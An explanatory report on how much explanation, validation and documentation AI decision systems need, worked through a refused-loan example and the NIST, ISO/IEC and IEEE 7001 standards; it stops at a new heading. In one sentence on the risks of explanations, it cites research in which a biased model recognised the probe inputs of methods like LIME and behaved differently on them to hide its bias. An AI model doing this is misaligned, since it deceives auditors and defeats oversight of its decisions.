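# How much explanation AI systems need, and how that varies by system and use

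## What it means to explain, validate and document an AI model

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI models to score people and make decisions about them. Laws, supervisors and standards bodies expect these organisations to answer for their models, mainly by explaining what a model produced, validating the model (checking that it works) and documenting it (keeping a written record of its purpose, design and limits). Those setting these expectations disagree about how much of this a given system needs and who should receive it. In the 1970s, researchers were already looking for ways to explain expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, because the rules had become too complex for users to follow. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) dates the present wave of interest to 2016, when engineers needed tools to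 make sense of deep neural networks and the European Union adopted the GDPR, its data protection law.

### A refused loan

Take a person who earns £30,000 a year, owes £20,000 and applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's model gives the application a risk score of 70. The bank lends only to applicants who score below 60, so it refuses.

Four parties now have questions. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused, whether there are grounds to contest the decision, and what would have to change for a later application to succeed. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) sets these three aims for explanations to people affected by automated decisions. The loan officer, who has to tell the applicant, wants to know whether to rely on the score in this case or override it. The bank's model validator, who checks models that other people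 built, wants to know how well the scores predict default over thousands of loans, and for which borrowers they are inaccurate. The supervisor, the public authority that oversees the bank, wants to know whether the bank has its models under control and can prove it.

An explanation that helps a loan applicant may be useless to the person validating the bank's model, and vice versa. The model's error rate on last year's loans gives the applicant nothing to act on. "Your income was too low" tells the applicant where to start, but the validator cannot judge from it whether low income predicts default among this bank's customers.

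The US standards agency NIST defines an *explanation* as the evidence or reasons given for a system's output or for the process behind it. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a loan, where the output is the decision to approve or deny. *Validation* means checking that a model works as intended for its use and finding out where it fails. Preferably, the people who do this are independent of the developers. *Documentation* is the written record of a model's purpose, data, design, tests and limits.

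A model can have any one of explanation, validation and documentation without the other two. For example, a manager might draw up a points table for loan applicants and show each of them how their points add up, but keep no record of where the points came from and never check whether high scorers default more often than low scorers. Every applicant who is refused would get a correct explanation, but nobody would know whether the table predicts default.

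A bank may also buy a model from a vendor that keeps the workings secret. The bank can still validate it by running old applications through it and comparing the scores with what the borrowers later did. If the analyst who ran the test then leaves without writing it up, the bank has a validated model that it can neither explain nor document. In their 2011 guidance on models, which is on the website of the FDIC (2024), the federal deposit insurer, US bank supervisors wrote that a bank that cannot see the code may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs slightly and watching the output) and on benchmarking against other models.

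Another bank may have extensive documentation of a model's data and design even though nobody has independently tested the model. Under NIST's broad definition, this documentation counts as an explanation of the process, but it does not give the reasons for any particular refusal.

In practice, explanation, validation and documentation support one another. Validators read the documentation and may also use explanation methods to test the model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), for example, lists "interpretability measures" among the ways to assess a model's design when reviewing its theory is impractical.

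### Transparency, explainability, interpretability

Writers define these terms differently. For Beaudouin and colleagues, transparency means making information about a system available for scrutiny, whether or not anyone can understand it. A bank that published every number inside a neural network would be transparent in this sense, even though the applicant would learn nothing from the numbers. Sheh and Monteath (2026) conclude in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that, for all but trivial problems, people can neither understand such a printout nor use it efficiently. Explainability usually also requires someone to turn the raw information into something intelligible.

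Beaudouin and colleagues treat explainability and interpretability as synonyms, and observe that data scientists prefer the latter word and policy documents the former. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, separate them, and their usage applies from here on:

- *Explainability* is how far someone can tell a person why a system gave an output.
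- *Interpretability* is how far a person can understand the model's inner workings.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework uses "explainable" and "interpretable" differently. Both properties come in degrees. An interpretable model is also explainable, but an explainable model may not be interpretable, because it is sometimes possible to give reasons for a model's outputs even when nobody can follow how it works.

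### A model people can read, and one they cannot

Here is an interpretable model for the loan, invented for illustration. The bank adds up the points and refuses anyone who reaches 60.

| Rule | Points |
|---|---|
| Every applicant starts with | 30 |
| Income below £45,000 | +20 |
| Income below £45,000 and debts above £15,000 | +20 |
| A missed payment in the past year | +15 |
| Less than a year in the current job | +5 |

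The applicant has a steady job and no missed payments, so the total is 30 + 20 + 20 = 70. Anyone can redo the sum, and can also see that debt matters only for people on low incomes. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself."

Whether people can understand a model depends on its size as well as its type. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that people can't understand even a plain weighted sum when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to it.

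Now suppose that the bank uses a black-box model, one whose workings people cannot follow. The model combines the results of a thousand decision trees (branching sets of yes-or-no questions) into one score. A patient reader could trace any single tree, but not all of them together. Secrecy can make even a simple model a black box, as the five-line table above would be to the bank if a vendor refused to disclose it.

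For the sake of comparison, let the thousand trees give the same scores as the table when only income and debt vary:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 30 | 30 |
| Low income | 50 | 70 |

With the black box, the bank can find these numbers only by submitting applications and noting the results. An explanation is called *post-hoc* if a separate method produces it after the fact, for a model that people cannot read directly. How well such explanations reflect what the model did is a large, separate question.

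### Local and global explanations

A local explanation covers one output, such as an applicant's score of 70, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves overall. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate local explanations mainly with customers, and global ones with developers, validators and regulators. A points table provides both, since the whole table is the global explanation and the sum of one applicant's points is the local one.

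Analysts have to construct a global explanation for a black box. They commonly use a partial dependence plot, which shows how the average output changes as they vary a single input. Suppose half of the bank's applicants have low incomes, and switching from low debt to high debt raises the score by 20 points for low earners but doesn't change it for higher earners. The plot would show only a gentle slope, the average rise of 10 points. An individual conditional expectation plot draws a separate line for each applicant, so it would show the difference between the two groups. Analysts can also build a global picture by collecting local explanations for a range of well-chosen cases.

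### Feature attribution and the Shapley calculation

A feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that divides a model's output among its inputs, called features. Lundberg and Lee introduced the best-known method, SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing credit among players who produce something together.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If we know the profit for every possible group of employees, we can calculate one employee's share by taking a weighted average of how much profit rises when that person joins each group.

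In the loan case, the inputs take the place of the employees and the risk score takes the place of the profit. The model needs a value for every input, so an input can't be left out the way an employee can. The analyst therefore chooses a reference applicant, and "removing" an input means replacing the real applicant's value with the reference value. Suppose the reference applicant has a higher income, low debt and a score of 30. The real applicant has a score of 70, so there are 40 points to divide among the inputs.

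The contribution of each input depends on the order in which we add it:

- Income first, then debt. Low income takes the score from 30 to 50, a rise of 20. High debt then takes it from 50 to 70, another 20.
- Debt first, then income. High debt leaves the score at 30, a rise of 0. Low income then takes it from 30 to 70, a rise of 40.

Averaged over the two orders, income receives (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points and debt receives (20 + 0) / 2 = 10, which together make up the rise of 40. The bank could tell the applicant that low income accounts for three quarters of the difference from the reference applicant and high debt for one quarter.

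The general formula does the same for any number of inputs:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *D* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out input *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* take the applicant's values and the rest take the reference values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, it is always one half.

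Lundberg and Lee justified this rule by proving that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three properties together. The contributions, added to the starting value, equal the model's output (local accuracy). An absent input receives a contribution of zero (missingness). If the model changes so that an input makes at least as large a difference as before in every combination of inputs, its contribution does not fall (consistency).

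The proof takes the definition of "absent" as given, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this choice remains open and has consequences, which the loan example shows can be large. Suppose the reference applicant has a higher income but high debt. That person's score is also 30, so there are still 40 points to explain. Because the two applicants no longer differ in debt, income now receives all 40 points and debt none. *The Explanation Game* (2019) states formally that attributions of this kind sum to the difference between the output and a reference output, so each attribution depends on who the applicant is compared with.

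Chen and colleagues report that analysts commonly average over many reference cases so that the result doesn't depend on just one. Analysts must also decide whether the substitute values should preserve the relationships between inputs, for example that people with low incomes tend to have smaller savings. If they do, the method can assign credit to an input that the model never uses, just because it is correlated with one that the model does use.

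The computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs give four combinations to score and twenty give more than a million, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample of combinations or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

An attribution also leaves out how the model used an input. Sheh and Monteath distinguish explanations that identify which attributes mattered from explanations of how they mattered. "Debt: 10 points" is an example of the first kind, and the points table, which has a line for low income and high debt together, is an example of the second.

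### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a year before SHAP, also produces attributions but reaches them by a different route. It starts from the idea that a model may be far too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. For the refused loan the procedure runs as follows:

1. Generate a large number of altered copies of the application, with some inputs changed.
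2. Run every copy through the black box and record its score.
3. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the real application, so that near neighbours count for more.
4. Fit a simple model to these weighted results, usually a weighted sum of a handful of inputs.
5. Report the weights in that simple model as the explanation.

LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$. The first term measures how badly *g* imitates the black box *f* near the case *x*, and the second penalises complexity. The method can query *f* without access to its internals. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain one output of a thousand-tree model, and the process took under three seconds on a laptop.

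The four loan scores show how much the contributions depend on step 3. If all four combinations of income and debt count equally, the best-fitting sum gives 30 points to low income and 10 to high debt, which in this example matches the Shapley values. If the fit leaves out the combination farthest from the applicant (higher income and low debt), it gives 40 to income and 20 to debt. Those figures are correct for small steps away from the applicant, since a higher income alone would lower the score by 40 and lower debt alone would lower it by 20. But they add up to 60, while the applicant's score is only 40 points above the reference applicant's. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings do not guarantee that the contributions add up to this difference, and worked out the weighting that does.

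Ribeiro and colleagues also gave an early demonstration of what a local explanation can reveal. They examined a model that classified newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism, and that was right on 94% of held-out test messages. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers and has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test score did not reveal this problem because the test messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern.

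### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have granted it had the income been £45,000. Their definition holds every other input constant, and ideally the change is the smallest one that produces the different result.

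The bank (or its software) finds one by varying the inputs, querying the model and keeping the altered application that is closest to the original and would be approved. This applicant has at least two. The score would drop to 30 with an income of £45,000, or to 50 with debts of £15,000 instead of £20,000, and either change is enough for approval.

Which change is smaller depends on how the bank compares a pound of yearly income with a pound of debt, and the smallest change may not be the most useful. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several possible changes and taking into account what the person can alter. Someone with no prospect of a 50% rise in salary may still be able to pay off £5,000 of debt.

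Counterfactuals and attributions can give different impressions of the same decision. Debt received only 10 of the 40 points in the Shapley calculation, yet reducing the debt alone would have reversed the refusal. An applicant deciding what to do next learns more from the counterfactual, while a loan officer who wants to see what pushed the score up may prefer the attribution.

A counterfactual also discloses very little about the model. Wachter and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the bank can provide a counterfactual without explaining the model's inner workings or revealing trade secrets. It shows how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, but not what logic the model uses or whether low income causes default.

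### Model cards and validation reports

Documentation ranges from a single page to many files. A *model card*, at the short end, is a summary that developers publish with a model. It typically covers the intended uses, the uses to avoid, the data behind the model, its measured performance (ideally for different groups of people) and its known limits. In the card for the loan model, the developers might warn that their data included few self-employed borrowers, which would help the loan officer decide when to doubt a score. Phillips and colleagues class model cards among explanations with fixed content, where the reader cannot ask a different question.

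Bank supervisors expect more. In *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect in May 2027, Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, wants documentation standards to cover how to set up and run the model, restrictions on its use, data handling, assumptions and method, the role of expert judgment, and the developers' own tests. The 2011 US guidance called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions.

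A *validation report* records what the validators examined and what they found. Under the Federal Reserve's current guidance, which replaced the 2011 text in April 2026, validation has three components. Validators assess whether the design and data make sense (conceptual soundness), compare outputs with what later happened (outcomes analysis), and keep checking the model as customers and markets change (ongoing monitoring). For the loan model, outcomes analysis means comparing past borrowers' scores with their repayments. The bank has no repayment records for people it refused, so the evidence of the model's accuracy is weakest for applicants like this one.

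The FDIC's text of the 2011 guidance called for a clear summary at the front of the report, covering the model's purpose, main results and major limitations. Under the Canadian guideline, the reviewer also recommends whether to approve the model, and a separate person or committee decides. A report on the loan model might recommend approving the model for salaried applicants, but having a person review every self-employed applicant until the bank has more data on them. The supervisor can then check whether the bank followed its reviewers' advice.

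## How NIST and other standards bodies define explainability

NIST defines an explanation, and sets out what makes one good, in a report called NISTIR 8312. Phillips and colleagues published it in September 2021, after a public workshop and a round of comments on a draft. They intended the report as a starting point for measuring the quality of explanations, and it contains no test that a system can pass or fail. In NIST's news release about the draft, Phillips said, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability."

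### Four principles

The report gives four principles for explainable systems:

- *Explanation*: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both.
- *Meaningful*: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only in the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

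The Explanation principle is deliberately easy to meet. Phillips and colleagues set no quality standard for it, so an explanation can be wrong, uninformative or unintelligible and still count. Even the bank's documentation of its loan model would satisfy the principle. The principle also does not specify how much evidence is enough.

Whether an explanation is meaningful depends on who receives it and what they want to know, which can change over time. A new loan officer may need every term spelled out, but a year later may want to hear only about the unusual features of a case. NIST did not set a way to measure whether an explanation is meaningful, but Phillips and colleagues describe several that researchers have used. Researchers can show people an explanation and ask them to predict what the system will do with a slightly different input, measure how fast and how accurately people complete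 a task with the explanation's help, or ask people how good the explanation was. These methods can give different results. For example, an applicant may rate a refusal letter as clear and still not know whether paying off £5,000 of debt would change the outcome.

Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who would have repaid the loan. The decision is a mistake, but the explanation is accurate if the letter correctly attributes the score of 70 to low income and high debt. The bank could also make the right decision and give the wrong reasons. Phillips and colleagues point out that researchers have standard measures of decision accuracy but are still developing them for explanation accuracy.

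NIST illustrates knowledge limits with a system that identifies species of birds. A picture of an apple is outside the system's domain, so the system should reply that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the system should reply that it found a bird but can't identify it. Each reply is both an answer and an explanation. In the loan example, a business that applies for credit through a system built for personal loans is like the apple, because it is outside the system's domain. A self-employed applicant is more like the blurry bird, because the bank's data has few examples of such applicants.

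The knowledge limits principle does not specify how confident a system must be, or how it should recognise that an input is outside its domain. A classifier trained only on birds may assign an apple to a species with high confidence. Phillips and colleagues left knowledge limits out of their survey of ways to evaluate explainable systems because they knew of little work on the subject.

### Why an understandable explanation can be false

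Suppose the bank writes to the applicant, "We refused your application because you have been in your job for less than a year." The letter satisfies the Explanation principle because it gives a reason, and the Meaningful principle because anyone can understand it. But the reason is false, since the applicant has a steady job and the 70 points came from income and debt. An applicant who believed the letter might wait a year, reapply with the same debts, and be refused again.

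Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this gap and added explanation accuracy to close it. But accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict. A printout of the bank's thousand trees would be completely accurate but useless to the applicant. A short explanation is easier to follow but leaves things out. NIST draws a comparison with a neuroscience professor, who would describe the same finding differently to a colleague, to an undergraduate, and to friends and parents.

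Phillips and colleagues give a US weather alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", as an example of a very short explanation. The first two words are the explanation and the rest is the alert. By some measures the explanation isn't very accurate, because it leaves out why forecasters issued the warning. They still consider the brevity appropriate, because a wide audience has to understand the message and act on it quickly. They therefore allow flexibility in how people measure accuracy.

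Phillips and colleagues do not say how much an explanation can leave out before it stops being accurate. This matters more for the loan than for the tornado, because people can take shelter without knowing what the radar showed. A letter that said only "your income was too low" would also be true, but it would omit that lower debt alone would have reversed the decision, and the applicant might give up on a loan they could still get. Phillips and colleagues found that writers on explainable AI disagree about whether meaningfulness or accuracy matters more, and they say the balance depends on the application, the users and the task.

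### From all outputs to some systems

The August 2020 draft was more demanding than the final version in some respects. The table paraphrases the draft's principles, as reproduced in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* (2020), next to the final ones.

| Principle | Draft, August 2020 | Final, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Evidence or reasons for all outputs | Evidence or reasons for outputs, processes or both |
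| Meaningful | Individual users can understand it | The intended audience can understand it |
| Explanation accuracy | Reflects the process that generated the output | Reflects the reason for the output, the system's process or both |
| Knowledge limits | Operates only in intended conditions *or* with enough confidence | Operates only in intended conditions *and* with enough confidence |

The change from "or" to "and" makes the last principle stricter. Read literally, the draft would have let a bird classifier label an apple if it was confident, while the final wording requires it to decline.

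But most of the argument was about the words "all outputs". Google (2020) objected that NIST seemed to assume that every AI system must be explainable and every explanation must meet all four principles. Someone who dislikes a film recommendation can scroll past it, and may not care why the app suggested it. Google wanted NIST to apply the principles in proportion to a system's risks. It also argued that a general account of how a system works, such as a model card, is sometimes more useful than reasons for each output, and that investigators can analyse a harmful output afterwards even if a product has no built-in explanation function. To illustrate the conflict between principles, Google used GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. An explanation that traced how all of these interacted would be incomprehensible, and computing one for each output would be infeasible.

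ITI (2020), a trade association of technology companies, made a similar case. It said an app that turns profile pictures into Renaissance portraits probably needs no explanation. It also warned that consumers who receive too many detailed explanations may tune them out, and that reliability testing or engineering controls can sometimes do more for safety. Google and ITI both had a commercial interest in lighter requirements, but Google said closer adherence to all four principles may be necessary for systems that review loan applications, and ITI said mortgage decisions call for an explanation.

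Microsoft (2020) wanted NIST to start by asking who needs to understand the system and for what purpose. In a lending system, for example, "user" could mean the loan officer or the applicant.

The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a think tank, criticised the knowledge limits principle. It argued that only a system's operator knows the setting well enough to judge when the system will cause harm, and that NIST was wrong to expect this of developers. The objection is only partly convincing. A vendor can't foresee every bank's customers, but it knows which kinds of borrowers its data covered and can build the model to flag applications from outside that range.

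In the final report, Phillips and colleagues accept that some AI systems may not need explanations, and apply the principles to systems that "are intended or required to be explainable." They do not say which systems those are, so a bank can learn from the report what a good explanation would be like, but not whether it owes the applicant one.

IEEE SA (2020), the standards arm of the engineering association IEEE, made a different complaint. It called the principles overlapping, inconsistent and ill-defined, and said that the draft should have shown how to use them to measure explanations. ITI, by contrast, asked NIST to state that nobody should use the principles for testing or certification yet, because people might trust a certified product more than they should. The final report reviews methods that researchers have tried, but it sets no metric or minimum score. An auditor could use the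 principles to organise a review of the bank's refusal letters, for example by asking whether each letter gives a reason, whether applicants understand it and whether it is true. But the auditor would have to choose the tests and the pass marks.

### Purpose and style

The draft listed five types of explanation by what they were for: benefiting the user, gaining acceptance from society, showing compliance, developing the system and benefiting its owner. IEEE SA criticised these definitions as circular. In the body of the final report, Phillips and colleagues replaced the list with two properties, purpose and style. An explanation's purpose is the reason someone wants it, and its style is how the system delivers it. They divide style into level of detail, degree of interaction and format.

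Explanations range in detail from sparse, such as "System processes slowed because of overheating," to extensive, such as a full report on how the system works.

Explanations allow three degrees of interaction. An explanation is *declarative* if the system always answers the same preset question, as when a loan system attaches a rationale to every decision. In a *one-way interaction*, the person chooses the question, for instance by selecting which factors to plot on a chart. A *two-way interaction* is a conversation in which the system can also ask for clarification or suggest other questions. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could do this. Chatbots now routinely hold such conversations, although their fluent answers may not accurately describe what the system did.

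Format covers text, speech, charts and alarms. An alarm can reach people who aren't paying attention, and its pitch or flashing pattern can indicate the kind of problem.

The right style of explanation depends on its purpose. A tornado alert has to be short, though Phillips and colleagues add that a little more information may help with people who ignore warnings after too many false alarms. A developer debugging a model may need a long, technical account of its internal steps and time to study it. In the loan case, a short letter with a way to ask follow-up questions might serve the applicant best, while the validator might need an extensive report and the ability to run queries.

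### Risks that explanations create

Phillips and colleagues also consider the risks of explanations. One explanation may reveal little about a model, but someone who collects many can piece together how it works. A competitor with enough refusal letters could reconstruct the bank's points table. Even a statement of what the system can't do reveals something about how it works. In its comment, Google mentioned the related danger that people might use explanations to game systems meant to protect the public.

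People may not read an explanation they can't understand, but they act on an inaccurate one, so it can do more damage. Phillips and colleagues describe a face examiner who compares two photographs while software indicates which parts of the face are useful. This can help the examiner judge the match if the information is accurate, but can lead to the wrong conclusion if it isn't. They also cite research in which a biased model detected the artificial inputs that explanation methods such as LIME generate and produced different outputs for them, which hid the bias.

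They set these risks against the benefits of explanation, which helps users understand the system better, developers improve it, and organisations comply with laws that require reasons. They offer no formula for weighing the two. The balance depends partly on who receives the explanation, since a bank can tell its own developers things it would not disclose to customers.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

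In January 2023, NIST released *AI RMF 1.0*, a broader guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It divides AI risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary, as the law firm Eversheds Sutherland noted in *New NIST AI framework offers guidance on risk management and governance* (2023).

The framework treats "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. In the chapter that defines them, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the agency distinguishes three terms by the question that each can answer:

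- *Transparency*: what happened in the system?
- *Explainability*: how did the system reach the decision?
- *Interpretability*: why did it reach that decision, and what does the decision mean to the user?

For the refused loan, the answer to "what" is that the model scored the application at 70 and the bank turned it down. The answer to "how" is the sum from the points table, 30 + 20 + 20. The answer to "why" is that the score estimates the risk of default, and 70 is above the highest score the bank accepts.

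In a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that NIST's usage is the reverse of theirs. They use "explainability" for the reasons behind an output and "interpretability" for the model's inner workings. Suppose a bank can tell every rejected applicant why it refused them, but none of its staff can follow the model's thousand decision trees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would call the model explainable but not interpretable, while under NIST's definitions it is closer to the opposite. A bank that requires "an interpretable model" in a vendor contract should therefore define the term.

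NIST places validity and reliability, rather than explainability, at the base of the framework and calls them a necessary condition of trustworthiness. It also warns that organisations may have to trade predictive accuracy against interpretability, or interpretability against privacy. According to NIST, analysis can show that a trade-off exists, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should be able to justify its choice openly.

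### What it takes to explain, validate and document a model

Under each of the four functions, NIST lists outcomes for organisations to achieve. One of them, MEASURE 2.9, is that the AI model is "explained, validated, and documented" and that people interpret its output in context, to inform responsible use and governance. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions for each outcome. Those for MEASURE 2.9 are in the *Measure* chapter, and a bank with a loan model could divide them up roughly as follows.

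NIST recommends inherently explainable models "when possible or available", such as decision trees, rule-based models and certain weighted sums. It also suggests that organisations make sure their systems produce post-hoc explanations and audit logs. Since an explanation may not summarise a complex model accurately, the organisation should use a variety of methods and test the results for properties such as fidelity to the model, consistency, robustness, ambiguity and resistance to manipulation. Before launch, the bank would also show sample explanations to loan officers and potential applicants to find out whether the explanations are accurate, clear and understandable.

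To validate the model, the bank would measure its performance and error rates for different demographic groups and other relevant segments. It would then keep testing for changes over time, particularly if the model updates itself on new data.

Documentation should cover the model type, input features, training algorithm, training and evaluation data, proposed uses, decision thresholds and ethical considerations. In the loan case, the bank would have to write down that it refuses anyone who scores 60 or more. NIST suggests recording this information in model cards and data statements (similar summaries for datasets).

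Under a neighbouring outcome, on transparency and accountability, NIST suggests keeping statistics on how often people override the system and on their complaints. If loan officers never override the model, either it makes few mistakes or they aren't really reviewing its decisions, and the bank should find out which.

The Playbook also lists questions for organisations to answer in writing, including what level of explainability or interpretability is required, given the purpose of the AI. This is the central question for anyone setting a requirement, and NIST leaves it to the organisation. An auditor can use MEASURE 2.9 to check whether the bank tested its explanations, reported errors by group and kept records, but not to decide whether the explanations are faithful enough, because NIST gives no minimum. Two banks could both report achieving the outcome even if one sent much better letters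 than the other.

These definitions may change, because NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards. In April 2026, NIST also published a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure.

### ISO/IEC: objectives, methods and vocabulary

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a technical specification, TS 6254, on objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability. It starts with what different stakeholders want from an explanation, then describes methods that can meet those objectives over a system's life. It could help the bank choose between an attribution and a counterfactual for its refusal letters, but it does not include criteria for judging the finished letters.

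A related standard, ISO/IEC 12792 (2025), classifies the kinds of information that make an AI system transparent and relates them to the needs of different stakeholders. A common classification makes it easier to compare what two vendors disclose, or to notice that one has left out a topic, but it doesn't establish that the disclosures are true.

### IEEE 7001: levels of transparency for different groups

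IEEE took a more direct approach to testing with its standard 7001, which it describes as setting out "measurable, testable levels of transparency" (IEEE, 2022). IEEE approved the standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022. It applies to autonomous systems, including software as well as robots. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who helped write the draft standard, explained the reasoning behind it in *IEEE P7001* and listed loan recommendation systems among the systems it covers.

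They define transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. They define explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can access. This is a third definition of the word, different from NIST's and from that of Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

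The standard distinguishes five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. It sets a scale for each group from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). A well-designed system of the time would generally already meet level 1, and higher levels go beyond normal practice. The table gives the levels for users from an abbreviated version that Winfield and colleagues published for robots. The last column, added for illustration, applies them to the loan model, with the loan officer as the user.

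| Level | For the user of a robot | For a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A guide to how income, debt and missed payments affect the score |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A screen on which the officer changes the inputs of made-up applicants and watches the score |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The reasons for this applicant's score of 70 |
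| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | An answer to "what if this applicant owed £15,000?" |
| 5 | Not defined | Not defined |

The levels for users aren't cumulative, so a designer can provide level 2 instead of level 1. The levels for accident investigators are cumulative and have different contents. Level 1 is a device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident. Level 2 is a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements. At level 3 the log follows a recognised standard and includes high-level decisions, at level 4 it also includes the reasons for them, and at level 5 the designers supply tools for visualising the log. A system can therefore reach a high level for investigators while staying at a low level for users.

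Winfield and colleagues show how this works with two imaginary products. The first is a talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes. They assess it at levels 1 and 2 for users, because parents receive a manual and an interactive guide. For the general public they assess it only at level 1, because it announces itself as a robot when it wakes up. The second is a hospital vacuum cleaner whose maker sets targets before designing it. For investigators, the maker goes no higher than level 3 because the machine has few behaviours and doesn't learn. Winfield and colleagues see value in making designers justify the levels they leave out. They recommend basing the choice of level on an assessment of the ethical risks, so the standard doesn't determine how much transparency a loan model needs.

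A system complies with the draft IEEE 7001 standard if it reaches level 1 for just one stakeholder group. Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want assessors to report the level for each group, along with the evidence. A vendor that advertised its loan model as "compliant with IEEE 7001" might have provided only a manual for loan officers.

Winfield and colleagues have no separate group for people who are subject to a system's decisions, so an applicant refused a loan would have to count as a user or a member of the public. The levels they describe for the public concern whether a system identifies itself as a machine and what data it collects, neither of which gives the applicant a reason for the refusal.

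A system meets each level if the required property is demonstrably present. This makes the standard easier to apply than NIST's principles, since two assessors should be able to agree on whether a loan system has a "why" function. Establishing that the function's answers are honest is much harder. Winfield and colleagues include honesty in the definition of transparency, but they do not describe how to measure how closely an answer matches what the system did. In 2021 they considered "why" and "what if" functions to be beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models have since made it easy to build a system that answers such questions in fluent prose, so having the function is now weaker evidence of transparency.

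The drafting group debated whether a raw log was enough or whether the system should put events in context. Context makes the information easier to use, but it requires the system to interpret its own behaviour, which can introduce errors and bias. The group was also unsure whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand what it does.

The standard also deals with validation only indirectly. At the lowest level for safety certifiers, the manufacturer must supply documents showing how it verified and validated the system. At higher levels, certifiers may need the source code and anything else needed to repeat the tests. An assessor can confirm that the bank's vendor has handed over this evidence without judging whether the model predicts default well enough to use.

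## The case for fitting explanation to the audience, the stakes and the cost

NIST's principles describe a good explanation but don't specify which systems need one. Many computer scientists, lawyers and financial supervisors say this depends on the case. They want organisations to work out who needs an explanation, how much harm the system could do and what the explanation would cost, and then explain as much as those facts justify.

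### Problems that nobody can fully specify

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that explanation is unnecessary when mistakes have no significant consequences, or when the problem is so well studied and the system so thoroughly validated in real use that people trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are systems that place online adverts, sort mail by postcode and keep aircraft from colliding. An aircraft collision could kill hundreds of people, so on this view high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation.

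The need for explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that the people who built the system could not write down everything they wanted from it. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this from uncertainty. Engineers may be uncertain where a missile is, but they can calculate how uncertain they are. Similarly, a bank can't be sure that an applicant with a score of 50 will repay, but it can count how many past borrowers with that score did. But the bank may also want a fair model without being able to define fairness precisely enough to cover every bias that matters. Measuring how often the model is wrong about repayment won't show whether it is fair, so someone has to look at its reasons.

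Safety testing can be incomplete in the same way, because engineers can't list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. Engineers may also optimize a system for a stand-in for the real goal. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a clinical system designed to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the treatment. Two clear goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may also conflict, and people may have to decide between them case by case.

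The argument explains why a low error rate may not be enough, but it doesn't rule out many systems, because few that make decisions about people have a complete specification. The exemption for well-tested systems also lasts only while conditions resemble those of the tests, and a loan model validated in good years may fail in a recession. Deciding which of the many incompletely specified problems deserve an explanation also requires considering what explanations cost.

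### The toaster and the loan

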